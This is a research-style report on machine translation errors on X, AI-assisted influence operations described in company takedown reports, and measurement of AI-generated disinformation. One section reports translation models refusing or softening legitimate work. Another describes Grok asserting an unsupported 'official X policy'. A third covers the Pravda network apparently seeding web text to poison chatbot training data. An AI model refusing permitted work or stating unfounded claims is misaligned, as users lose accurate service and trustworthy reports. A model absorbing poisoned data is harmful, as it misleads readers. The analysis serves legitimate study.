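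When a reporter asked, Grok said this was "an official X policy", according to Israel Hayom's *The strange case of X and Hebrew policy* (2025). Asking Grok again would not verify its answer. The newspaper doubted the claim, partly because X still offered translation for at least some Hebrew posts.

al-bab did treat the blocking as real, and reported that X later abandoned it. Its author asked Grok for a Hebrew post that sounded worse in translation, and Grok offered a sports fan's boast of having "slaughtered" the other team. From this the author inferred that X was searching for violent words. But users were finding that harmless posts failed to translate, which fits a technical fault at least as well as a policy. Some Hebrew posts may well have failed on X too. The claim that X withheld them deliberately rests on Grok's word.

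Evidence against the rumour that X had suspended Hebrew translation was available early. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) preserves a correction, proposed by 17 November, in which a user pointed out that several Hebrew replies in the same thread could be translated. Three days later, Elhusseiny's *Grok Suspends Hebrew Translations on X* (2025), published on the fact-checking site Misbar, still reported the suspension as fact and said Grok had confirmed it. The same article mentioned Musk's remark, about an earlier incident, that Grok didn't know why its own account had been suspended. Ground News' *X Reinstates Translation From Hebrew After Mockery for Hiding Genocidal Language* summarises a report by The Canary, a British website, that X had brought the feature back, so working translation was treated as a reversal of the suspension rather than as evidence against it.

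*Misinformation on X Quickly Morphs Into Antisemitic Narratives*, by the campaign group Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, tracked more than 200,000 posts on the subject, presumably including some that rebutted the rumour. It reported that one post had more than nine million views. Many users claimed that Jews controlled X or enjoyed special protection there. Red Pill Media made the accusation before the chatbot Grok did, but Grok's version looked like an admission by the platform.

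### Softening and refusal

Grok also claimed that machine translation made Hebrew posts sound more violent than they were. Controlled studies of other models have more often found the opposite. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) tested three small language models on four collections of English and French social media posts that people had already translated. The human translators of all four had followed guidelines that kept the swearing, but Google's Gemma 2 tended to soften it. A French user's vulgar complaint about being woken up became "a rough awakening", and a crude warning not to mess with America became, in German, a request not to disturb it. When the prompt asked it to keep profanity, Gemma came closer to the original but sometimes invented swear words.

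The usual scoring methods can miss such changes. Nishimwe and colleagues used COMET, a program that scores a machine translation, here out of 100, by comparing it with a human one. The mild version of the complaint scored 72.70, and a version that kept the vulgarity scored 73.02. The researchers ignored differences of less than half a point, so by their rule the two versions were equally good. A model could therefore remove the anger from thousands of posts without a noticeable drop in its score.

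Models can also refuse to translate. Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 3 per cent of requests on one of the four collections, and up to 8 per cent when the instructions said to keep profanity. Refusals are much rarer for ordinary text. In *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of translation between Slavic and other languages, two older models were given general test sentences. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55 per cent of them and PaLM 2 for 0.12 per cent. Refusals are more common for accounts of violence. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, used Google's Gemini to translate the memoir of an 18th-century Ottoman prisoner of war, and Gemini's safety filters flagged 14 to 23 per cent of the manuscript. These studies used different models and counted different things, but a post about a stabbing is more like the memoir than like a general test sentence.

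Whether a model refuses also depends on whom the text attacks. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech in milder words. The models refused disproportionately often when the text attacked people for their nationality, religion or politics, the usual targets of inflammatory stories. This result may not hold for translation. If it does, models would refuse to translate some of the most openly hateful posts but translate milder ones that make the same case.

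Developers can remove most of this obstacle by training a model further on translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, had Llama 3.1 and a version with such training translate abusive posts from 17 languages into English. Another program estimated the probability that each output was a refusal and counted those above 0.95. The extra training lowered the refusal rate in every language. People then checked a small sample of the outputs that the program had counted as the original model's refusals. The paper's text describes the program as highly accurate, but its table shows that only 70 per cent of the Ukrainian cases and 40 per cent of the Arabic ones were real refusals. The original model's refusal rate in Arabic is therefore probably well below the measured one. The retrained model translated every post in the sample.

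To test for sharpening, *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents a translation system for 1,600 languages, measured "added toxicity". A classifier gives the original a score z for how abusive it is, and does the same for the translation. Because such classifiers are harsher on some languages than others, the researchers subtract μ, the average score of harmless sentences in the same language:

Δ = (z of translation − μ of its language) − (z of original − μ of its language).

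Suppose a Spanish post scores 1.0 and harmless Spanish text averages −2.0, while the English translation scores 0.5 and harmless English text averages −3.0. The raw score has fallen, but Δ is 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5, so the translation is slightly more abusive than the original, relative to what is normal in each language. The study found that its own systems and two others reliably preserved the toxicity of the original. However, an average Δ near zero could still include some posts that became harsher and others that became milder. The measure also depends on a classifier that may miss hostility expressed in polite words, and it would hardly change if a translation mistakenly replaced "In Spain" with "In Italy".

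### Meaning, tone and political slant

Models rarely drop a "not", which would reverse a sentence's meaning. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that they kept negation almost perfectly in most of the languages tested. Chinese seemed to be an exception, but about 90 per cent of the apparent errors from Chinese into English were correct translations that the automatic check had failed to recognise, such as "unclear" for "not clear".

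Moral meaning also mostly survives translation. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, found an average similarity of 0.89 between Polish texts and their English translations, and software that sorts texts by moral theme did almost as well on the translations as on the originals. Translation preserved slang, vulgarity and cultural references less well.

Strong emotion is harder to preserve. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) compared machine and human translations at twenty points of high emotional intensity. The machine translations stayed close to the human version at only 38 to 46 per cent of these points. That measure counts a passage as lost whether its emotion became too strong or too weak, and results from novels may not apply to captions. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) used small models to translate texts into a second language and back.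 Some intense emotions faded markedly in the worst set-ups and very little in the best, which included a prompt that mentioned emotion.

Evidence of political slant is patchier. *We're Cooked!* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Levit and colleagues that found a leftward bias in translations from Hebrew to English and a rightward bias from English to Hebrew, though not consistently across models. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used European Parliament speeches in 21 languages (420 ordered pairs) and found that models translated some parties' speeches better than others'. A party whose speeches are translated badly may look less coherent abroad even though its position hasn't changed.

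### Widely used and low-resource languages

*Translate, then Detect* found that translating posts into English before checking them for abuse helped more in languages with more text to train on. The web collection it used to measure how much text each language has holds about 605 million documents in Russian and 280,000 in Amharic. The result suggests, indirectly, that hostile meaning survives translation better from Russian than from Amharic.

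Some common errors matter a great deal in a crime report. People who reviewed translations for *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) often found singular pronouns translated as plurals, which could turn one attacker into several. They also warned of stereotypes, particularly in translations from low-resource languages. Many languages, including Turkish and Persian, use the same pronoun for men and women. A translator into English has to choose "he" or "she", so a model that guesses may specify a suspect's sex when the original didn't. *Translate With Care* (2025) assembled 3,950 difficult cases from six languages with such pronouns and found that even leading models struggled with them.

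Machine translation can also lose coded hostility. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) tested translation from Singapore's colloquial English into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Examples in the prompt helped models keep the abusive tone, but implied insults could still disappear. Chatbots may also miss an insult in one language that they would recognise in another. According to The Algemeiner's *Silicon Valley's Language Models Don't Debunk Persian Language Antisemitism, Report Says* (2026), researchers put the same eight prompts to chatbots in English and Persian. The chatbots consistently rejected antisemitic ideas in English but often softened or ignored them in Persian. The researchers tested answers rather than translations, but a model that misses a slur may well translate it as an ordinary adjective.

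X's translations have gone wrong in smaller languages too. Ground News' *The Royal Won the Cup but Grok Translated the Celebration Txuriurdin* summarises a Spanish report from April 2026 about a post partly in Basque. The post described celebrations in San Sebastián after the local football club, Real Sociedad, won the King's Cup, but Grok's translation named the rival club, Athletic, as the winner. Readers who need the translation are the least likely to notice the mistake, which any local reader would spot at once.

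### What would measure the error rate

Maldita.es's tests prove that X's machine translation moved events from one country to another. Maldita.es repeated the result on its own account, which rules out a faked screenshot. The tests can't show how often this happens, because the cases came from users' complaints and a search for more errors, not from a sample fixed in advance. Maldita.es did use such a sample in a separate study with the University of Jaén, which put 766 queries to Grok about 46 viral items from the 2026 World Cup. *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026) reports that about four in ten answers were wrong, but that rate covers only a chatbot's answers on one subject, not translations.

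A similar study of translation would randomly sample posts that X translates, separately for each language pair, and include a separate sample of posts about crimes and riots. Researchers would record the original and the translation at the same time, since X can change a translation later, as it may have done with the question about Israel. Two bilingual readers would then check each translation against its original for changes of place, culprit, nationality and number. For changes of opinion, they could use the scheme in *Stance Drift* (2026), which places messages on a five-point scale and separates those that became more extreme, more moderate or neutral from those that switched sides or gained an opinion the original lacked.

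The sample has to be large if errors are rare. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, researchers need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

posts. For an error rate of 1 per cent and a margin of half a point, n is about 1,520 for each pair of languages. The readers will also miss some errors. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of translation scoring, created test items by swapping names and reversing the meaning of sentences, and researchers could plant similar errors among the posts. If the readers caught 90 of 100 planted errors, nine real ones would imply about ten.

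Researchers would also need to weight each error by its audience. Suppose 1,000 posts have ten million views between them and ten of the posts are wrongly translated, an error rate of 1 per cent. If one of those ten has two million views and the others almost none, about 20 per cent of the views went to a post with an error. This figure would overstate the number of people who saw a wrong version, because most readers may have seen the original. The two million views of the Spanish police video include those from people who read it in Spanish. If 3 per cent of the views came from people who use X in French, the false location had about 60,000 views.

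Some of those readers would have noticed the uniforms. To find out how many, researchers could show the video with the wrong caption to one random group and with the right caption to another, then ask both groups where it happened.

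## Takedown reports on influence operations that translate and generate with AI

X's software seems to have accidentally misreported a clash with police in Spain as happening in France. People who run influence operations distort stories on purpose, and many of them now use AI for some of the writing and translating. Outsiders know this mainly from takedown reports, in which a company or agency describes an influence operation that it has found or removed. These reports are the best evidence that propagandists use AI, but they are much weaker evidence that AI has helped them reach more people.

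### Who writes the reports

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can see what an operator typed into their chatbots, and that sometimes includes more than propaganda. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT polish work reports about their own operation. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports, from which OpenAI learned of a much larger covert effort against critics at home and abroad.

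An AI company can't see what happens to a text after an operator copies it out of the chat window. To trace it, the company has to search social media, where it may not recognise a text the operator has edited. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different companies' models at different stages, so an operator refused by one model may just switch to another. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer leaves no records with any company.

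Social media companies such as Meta can tell which accounts share a device, who follows them and what they spend on advertising. Meta's report on early 2025 describes a network from China that posted in Burmese, Mandarin and Japanese to people in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan, with about 15,700 accounts following its Facebook pages. But a platform usually can't tell from a Burmese post whether a person or a program translated it.

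State agencies work mostly from public posts and look for foreign operations. VIGINUM, the French government's unit against foreign digital interference, has no mandate to investigate a purely French campaign. The EU's diplomatic service reports annually on what it calls foreign information manipulation. Its March 2025 report covers 505 incidents from 2024, and 88 per cent of the recorded activity was on X. Operators do favour X, but monitors can also search it far more easily than WhatsApp groups.

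Research firms such as Graphika, which maps networks of accounts, also use public posts. They can follow an operation across platforms, but they have to infer the use of AI from traces in the text, which a careful editor can remove.

Some companies that publish takedown reports also have a stake in the findings. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed Chinese accounts that were posting against data centres in the United States. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, pointed out that OpenAI needs such data centres and isn't neutral, though OpenAI did not claim that foreigners were behind Americans' opposition to them.

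### The Breakout Scale

Few takedown reports attempt to measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind. Many instead use the Breakout Scale, which ranks an operation by how far its material has spread beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, now principal investigator at OpenAI, proposed the scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution.

| Category | How far the operation has got |
|---|---|
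| 1 | Its material stays in one community on one platform. |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its own circle on any of them. |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms. |
| 4 | News organisations repeat its material to their own audiences. |
| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person takes it up. |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or another concrete action, such as violence. |

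In October 2026 OpenAI gave a Category 5 rating for the first time. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report by OpenAI, describes a group in Russia, which the company named Dark Clark, that secretly ran a research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. One of the group's TikTok videos falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Such a video would have been in Category 1 if only one circle of TikTok users had seen it, and in Category 2 if it had also been posted on Facebook and X without drawing a response. It would have reached Category 3 only if strangers on several platforms had shared it.

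Another story went further. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators said they had written to schools in Lima in May while posing as the regional education authority. The message told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose followers many Poles associate with massacres. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, which meets Category 4. Some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, which fits Category 5. Category 6 would have required something like a new rule for Peru's schools or an attack on Ukrainians.

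The same group also exploited anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026. It released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company revealed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government publicly denied this. No other operation in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 reports came closer to reframing a local crisis while it was happening. ChatGPT's part was small. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) says the operators used it to write scripts for recordings and to forge leaked documents.

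The scale rates an operation by the furthest point it reached, not by the size of its audience. One politician's comment on one story can raise the whole operation to a 5, even if most of its other material went unnoticed. A video that stayed on TikTok couldn't score higher than a 2, even with ten million views. The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in the same report earned a 4 because small and medium-sized news sites had published almost 100 of its articles under seven invented bylines. One of those sites had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

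Companies also apply the scale differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, puts a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category 3 because matching videos had appeared on several channels on three platforms. But Anthropic found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond those accounts, so the operation is a Category 2 by Nimmo's definitions. OpenAI rated a Russian operation a low 3 only because it saw some signs of a genuine audience. Averages across the two companies' ratings therefore mean little.

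Follower counts also need careful interpretation. OpenAI found one propaganda account on X with 17,000 followers that had posted for three days in 2014 and then been silent until mid-2024. Its operators had probably taken over an abandoned account along with its followers.

### What the operators used AI for

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, described two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. All five used its models to write text, mostly comments and short posts. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates the websites of well-known newspapers, and an Iranian propaganda site also used them to translate articles. None of the five rated higher than 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures impact from 1 to 6, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Decoder noted that some operators posted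 the chatbot's system messages by mistake.

By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 operations. The table shows nine that OpenAI and Anthropic described between August and October 2026.

| Operation | What AI did | Evidence of an audience | Rating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark, Russia | Internal reports, forged documents, scripts for recordings | Press stories, fact-checks, official denials | 5 | OpenAI |
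| False bylines, Iran | Polishing of English articles, emails to editors, comments | Almost 100 published articles, few reactions | 4 (comments: 2) | OpenAI |
| "Burke Institute", Russia | Posts and replies, mostly in English, and logos | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| Three propaganda institutions, Iran | Plans, manuals and texts in six languages | Friendly channels on an Iranian messaging app | 3 | Anthropic |
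| Fake news for the Awami League, Bangladesh | Bengali headlines and stories, prompts for images | None beyond the channels that carried it | 3 | Anthropic |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, United Arab Emirates | Reports, UN testimony, profiles of politicians | None confirmed | 3 | Anthropic |
| Campaign for the Iranian opposition group MEK | Persian messages in a real activist's name, avatars | None confirmed | 2 | Anthropic |
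| Posts on Kenyan politics | Tweets in batches of 50 | None | 1 | Anthropic |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles in Russian and Spanish, captions and scripts for television | One matched post with about 2,000 views, some text broadcast | None given | Anthropic |

All nine operations used AI to write. In at least four, the operators produced text in a language other than the one they worked in. These were the two Russian cases rated below Dark Clark and the two Iranian cases that were state-aligned or commercial. Four operations used AI to produce or help produce images, avatars or audio. Nine cases are too few for meaningful percentages, and the companies chose which ones to publish. Anthropic says it published its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse. OpenAI's ratings rose from 1 and 2 in June 2026 to 4 and 5 in October, which could reflect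 better operations, more selective reporting or luck.

Translation helped most in operations that already had an audience. Anthropic banned a former editor-in-chief of the Moldovan branch of Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. This person had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles. A contractor used it to translate Telegram posts into Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service. Anthropic concluded that this work would normally have taken a whole editorial team. But Sputnik has employed such teams for years, so Claude may have saved it wages without increasing what it published. Anthropic could not determine what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. It found one exact match on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel, with 2,090 views, and another on Sputnik Africa's X account. The Russian agency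 RIA Novosti carried similar, slightly reworded headlines, and light editing may have hidden many more matches.

The three Iranian institutions had Claude rework official bulletins into Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to cover 20 languages. But the distribution that Anthropic documented most clearly was to Persian speakers in Iran, on the Iranian messaging app Eitaa. Anthropic did not show that the Malay or Spanish versions found an audience.

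Poor translation can also give an operation away. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose index of national "sovereignty" flattered Russia. An article on its website called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans had called the government the "traffic light" coalition after the colours of its three parties. Someone had evidently written the article in Russian or a related language and machine-translated it, though not with OpenAI's models. The operators had told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian from their social media posts, but took less care with the site. They also asked for Russian summaries of what their own Telegram channels had published. The institute disputed press coverage of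 the findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

AI can also take over the running of accounts, which Musser's cost calculation leaves out. In an operation for hire that Anthropic reported earlier, Claude decided when fake accounts would comment on, like or share real users' posts. The operators of a Malaysian political platform used Claude to build dashboards for more than 1,000 fake X accounts, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister. Their dashboard showed millions of views for another official, which Anthropic could not verify. Operators can fake view counts, the usual measure of an operation's audience.

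Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) that influence operators had used Google's model Gemini for research, writing and localisation, but that none of these attempts had produced a breakthrough. It had not found the resulting texts in circulation, which could mean that the operators never used them or that Google failed to recognise them. The September 2026 edition describes a shift towards more autonomous uses of AI, including by influence operators, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Meta also reported in 2024 that generative AI had given the operations it removed only incremental gains.

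Generating images and voices is the fastest-growing use of AI in influence operations. Microsoft counted more than 200 cases in July 2025 in which foreign adversaries had used AI to create fake content, over twice as many as in July 2024. In the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload, Google Threat Intelligence Group found videos that began with a real journalist's report and continued in what was probably a clone of the journalist's voice. The campaign had long put the logos of real media on fake videos, and AI improved this impersonation.

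Microsoft also described a Chinese-linked network that exploited the wildfires that killed about a hundred people on the Hawaiian island of Maui in August 2023. The network claimed that the US government had started the fires to test a "weather weapon", illustrated the claim with AI-made pictures of burning roads and houses, and published it in at least 31 languages. Microsoft saw little evidence that Chinese campaigns of this kind had changed opinions. As with the French unrest of 2026, the event was real and only its cause was invented, but here a single network produced every version.

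### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites, many named after a country or a language, that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and counted 193 sites at the time. The sites publish almost no original content. Software collects, translates and posts the material around the clock.

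The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, or almost 10,000 a day. Matching that by hand would take about a thousand translators, each translating ten articles every day. This is the strongest case for the claim that automation increases output, because an operation is unlikely to pay that many people to do this work. However, the network could have used ordinary machine translation rather than a language model.

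The network picks up real local incidents when Russian channels comment on them and repeats those channels' fabrications, but it invents no local incidents itself. A reader in Lisbon gets Moscow's view of events, with no local knowledge added. Judged by its traffic, the network was a failure. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that the main English-language site averaged fewer than 1,000 unique visitors a month.

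Some researchers think the network was never meant for human readers. The American Sunlight Project suggested that its purpose was to fill the web with text that AI companies would later collect as training data, and called this "LLM grooming". NewsGuard then tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from somebody trying to produce disinformation. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, and 56 of the 450 (one in eight) linked to the network.

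In August 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported much lower figures in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent mentioned a Pravda site, sometimes to debunk it. The sites came up mainly on obscure subjects about which reliable sources had published little. The researchers blamed these gaps, which they called data voids, rather than deliberate grooming of the chatbots.

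Much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked only about claims it knew the network had spread, and in a third of its requests it posed as someone who wanted false material, so its rate is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see. Neither test can establish that the network's articles got into any model's training data. A link shows that the chatbot found the page in a live web search. A false claim without a link could have come from the network, from RT or from any of the Telegram channels that the network copies. Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking about claims that appeared only on Pravda sites, first with web search switched on and then with it off.

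If Alyukov and colleagues are right about data voids, the network might matter most for local incidents. In the first hours after a stabbing in a small town, there may be almost no reliable information about it in Slovak, for example. A Pravda page in Slovak could then be among the few sources a chatbot finds, however few people visit the site. No published test seems to have examined such a case.

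### Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that Clemson University researchers identified in 2023. It publishes few stories but makes each from scratch. VIGINUM's May 2025 study covers 77 of its operations over about a year and a half. In most, a supposed witness or whistleblower makes an accusation on video, a website that looks like a local or little-known news outlet repeats it, and influencers spread it.

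The operation usually invents the incidents. During the 2024 US election campaign, it claimed that Kamala Harris had injured a girl in a hit-and-run in San Francisco years earlier. Microsoft found that an actor had played the victim and that the "local" news site carrying the story was only days old. AI fills the fake news sites with other articles and sometimes supplies a face or a voice. In the Harris case, people did the most important work, thinking of an accusation that Americans would find plausible and acting it out.

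Storm-1516 has the largest audience of the three networks. NewsGuard counted 55.8 million views on X for five of the network's false claims about France between December 2024 and March 2025, across almost 39,000 posts, or about 1,400 views per post. Some of those posts may have been rebuttals. Storm-1516 also produced the false story about a book by Péter Magyar's former wife. StopFake attributes part of the audience for a Russian post about the book to X's automatic translation, but a Spanish post also passed a million views, and Spanish speakers could read it without translation. ATAFIMI's monitors also found a copy of the Israeli newspaper Haaretz's website with a story that Ukraine wanted Israel's help to find a private jet carrying 800 kilograms of gold. Haaretz denied having published it.

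These figures don't show what AI contributed. Influencers with large followings posted the stories, and would presumably have posted them even if a person had written the fake website. To isolate AI's effect, researchers need an outlet that switched to AI on a known date, as the site DCWeekly did.

### Falsos Amigos

In August 2025, Graphika described a Chinese-linked network that it named Falsos Amigos, Spanish for "false friends". The network's eleven websites and their social media accounts posed as independent news outlets and published in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. Their articles came from the English-language service of CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. Graphika concluded that the operators had almost certainly used AI to translate and summarise the articles.

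CGTN already publishes in French and Spanish, so the operators could have copied those versions. Running the English text through a model produces new wording, so a search for copied sentences won't trace it back to the broadcaster. Translation here served mainly to hide the source, as Graphika also suspected. Similarly, the Malaysian platform in Anthropic's report republished articles from Xinhua, CGTN and Sputnik as independent Malaysian journalism.

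The network relied on CGTN's general news and commentary, and Graphika did not report that the network had exploited any particular local incident. There is also no sign that it had a large readership. When Graphika reviewed nine influence operations later in 2025, it found that AI had helped them publish more, but that the content was often crude and drew little engagement.

### Why most detected operations reached few people

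Most detected operations have small audiences. Two common explanations are that AI adds little, and that investigators catch only clumsy operators while missing skilled ones.

The ratings give some support to the view that AI adds little. Dark Clark got the highest rating OpenAI has given, but it used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports. Most of what its research centre published was written by recruits in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The Kenyan operator, who mass-produced tweets, reached nobody. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI found across its 30 cases that operations that got material into real news outlets tended to travel further than those that relied on fake accounts. If the hard part is getting someone with an audience to repeat a story, making text easier to produce won't help much.

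But low engagement doesn't prove that AI made no difference, because most such operations had tiny audiences before they used it. Suppose AI lets an operator write ten times as many posts, and total views rise from 2,000 to 20,000. If no outsider shares the posts, the operation stays in Category 1 of the Breakout Scale despite the tenfold increase. An operation could also use AI to reach the same few people at a tenth of the cost and spend the savings on influencers.

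The bias from reporting only detected operations could be large. Suppose that 80 of 100 operations are clumsy and 20 are skilled, and that half of the skilled ones reach the news media but none of the clumsy ones do. If investigators find half of the clumsy operations and a tenth of the skilled ones, their reports will cover 40 clumsy and 2 skilled operations, and on average one of those 42 will have reached the media. Readers would conclude that about 2 per cent of operations reach the media, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

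Some evidence suggests that investigators find clumsy operators more easily. The Svetofor coalition and the system messages that operators posted in 2024 were mistakes, and better translation software would have avoided the first. Such clues will become rarer as tools improve, so a fall in the number of detected operations wouldn't necessarily mean that fewer exist.

However, investigators also catch skilled operators. They have known about Storm-1516 since 2023, and its stories still reach millions. Unlike a platform, an AI company can find operators through their requests, even if nobody reads the resulting posts. This is probably one reason why its reports include so many failures, but it can also expose skilled operators. AI may have made the Burke Institute and Dark Clark easier to catch. OpenAI found the Burke Institute by starting from a few AI-written posts, and Dark Clark's internal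 reports revealed much of its organisation.

Leaks provide a little evidence that doesn't depend on detection. In 2024 journalists obtained internal documents from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelganger. The documents showed that the company was keen to impress its clients and counted attention from Western investigators as a success. OpenAI also found that Dark Clark's operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. If operators exaggerate to their superiors, their claims are not good evidence of reach, even when an AI company has copies of them.

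Researchers could also estimate how many operations go undetected by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose OpenAI finds 30 operations in a year, a research firm working only from public posts finds 20, and 6 appear on both lists. OpenAI has then found 6 of the firm's 20, or 30 per cent. If it finds the same share of all operations, there are about

30 × 20 / 6 = 100

in total, and 44 different ones are on at least one list, so 56 remain undetected. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every operation is equally easy to find. Neither is true. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and clumsy operators are more likely to appear on both lists. Both faults increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Operators who never use ChatGPT have the opposite effect, since they can appear only on the firm's list. The estimate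 would also cover only the number of operations, and the undetected ones might have larger or smaller audiences than the rest.

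## Measurements of AI-generated content in circulation

Takedown reports cover only the operations that investigators found, so they can't show how much of the inflammatory material in circulation comes from AI. Estimating that share requires a large collection of posts gathered for another purpose and a way to identify which contain AI-generated text or images. The closest studies use posts that fact-checkers examined or that X users flagged as misleading, so they leave out most true stories with a hostile message.

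### Machine-written text in disinformation datasets

In *Beyond Speculation* (2025), Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues searched for machine-written text in MultiClaim, a collection of social media posts in many languages that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. It holds about 25,000 posts for each year from 2021 to 2023, and some from the first months of 2024. The researchers made two detectors by training Google's Gemma 2 model on two different sets of human and machine texts. They counted a post as machine-written only if one detector put the probability of that at 1 and the other put it above 0. In Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, they ignored probabilities of 1 from one of the detectors, because it had wrongly flagged more than a tenth of human texts in those languages.

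By this rule, the machine-written share rose from 0.93 per cent in 2021 to 1.85 per cent in 2023 and 2.15 per cent in early 2024. Among languages with at least 1,000 posts, Polish (4.7 per cent) and French (4.2 per cent) had the highest shares. The share was 0.64 per cent on Twitter, 1.29 per cent on Facebook and 1.5 per cent on Instagram.

Shares this small depend heavily on the detectors' mistakes. Macko and colleagues measured these on five collections of texts whose origin they knew. The false-positive rate, the share of human texts that the detectors wrongly flagged, ran from 0.25 to 5.79 per cent. The true-positive rate, the share of machine texts that they caught, ran from about 50 to 99 per cent. On the collection of social media posts, which most resembles MultiClaim, the rates were 1.08 and 49.88 per cent. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 fact-checked posts are machine-written. With those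 rates, the result would be:

| | Machine-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Posts the detectors flag | 50 | 107 | 157 |

The measured share of machine-written posts is 1.57 per cent, but the true share is 1 per cent, and people wrote two-thirds of the flagged posts. The detectors would flag 108 posts even if none were machine-written.

Macko and colleagues assumed that at least 93 per cent of the flagged posts were correctly identified, because that was their worst result on the five test collections. But machine texts made up at least half of each collection, and 87 per cent of the social media one. When nearly all the texts come from machines, there are few human texts to flag by mistake. When machine texts are rare, the texts flagged by the same detectors are machine-generated much less often.

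A standard correction removes the expected errors from the total:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

For 2023 this gives (1.85 − 1.08) / (49.88 − 1.08), or 1.6 per cent. For 2021 it gives a negative number, so the detectors must have made fewer false alarms on MultiClaim than on the test posts. If every flag in 2021 was a false alarm, which is plausible because ChatGPT didn't exist yet, the false-alarm rate was 0.93 per cent. With that rate, the true share is 1.9 per cent for 2023 and 2.5 per cent for early 2024. The published totals are about right because the false alarms and the missed texts nearly cancel. But people probably wrote about half of the posts flagged in 2023.

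The differences between languages are less reliable than the totals. If the detectors wrongly flag 4 per cent of Polish posts and 1 per cent of English ones, most of the Polish lead is an error. Comparing Polish posts from 2021 with those from 2023 would remove much of that problem. Macko and colleagues also inferred from the rise in the detectors' average scores that 1.5 to 15 per cent of the 2023 posts were machine-written. The upper figure comes from a detector whose average score was already 0.27 in 2021, so it evidently gives high scores to much human writing.

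The researchers also ran the same detectors on Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, flagging more than 10 per cent of the French texts, 4.7 per cent of the English ones and under 0.5 per cent of those in Hebrew, Hindi and Arabic. They flagged 3.27 per cent of fake articles about US elections and 2.61 per cent of real ones, so AI-written text was apparently almost as common in real news as in fake news.

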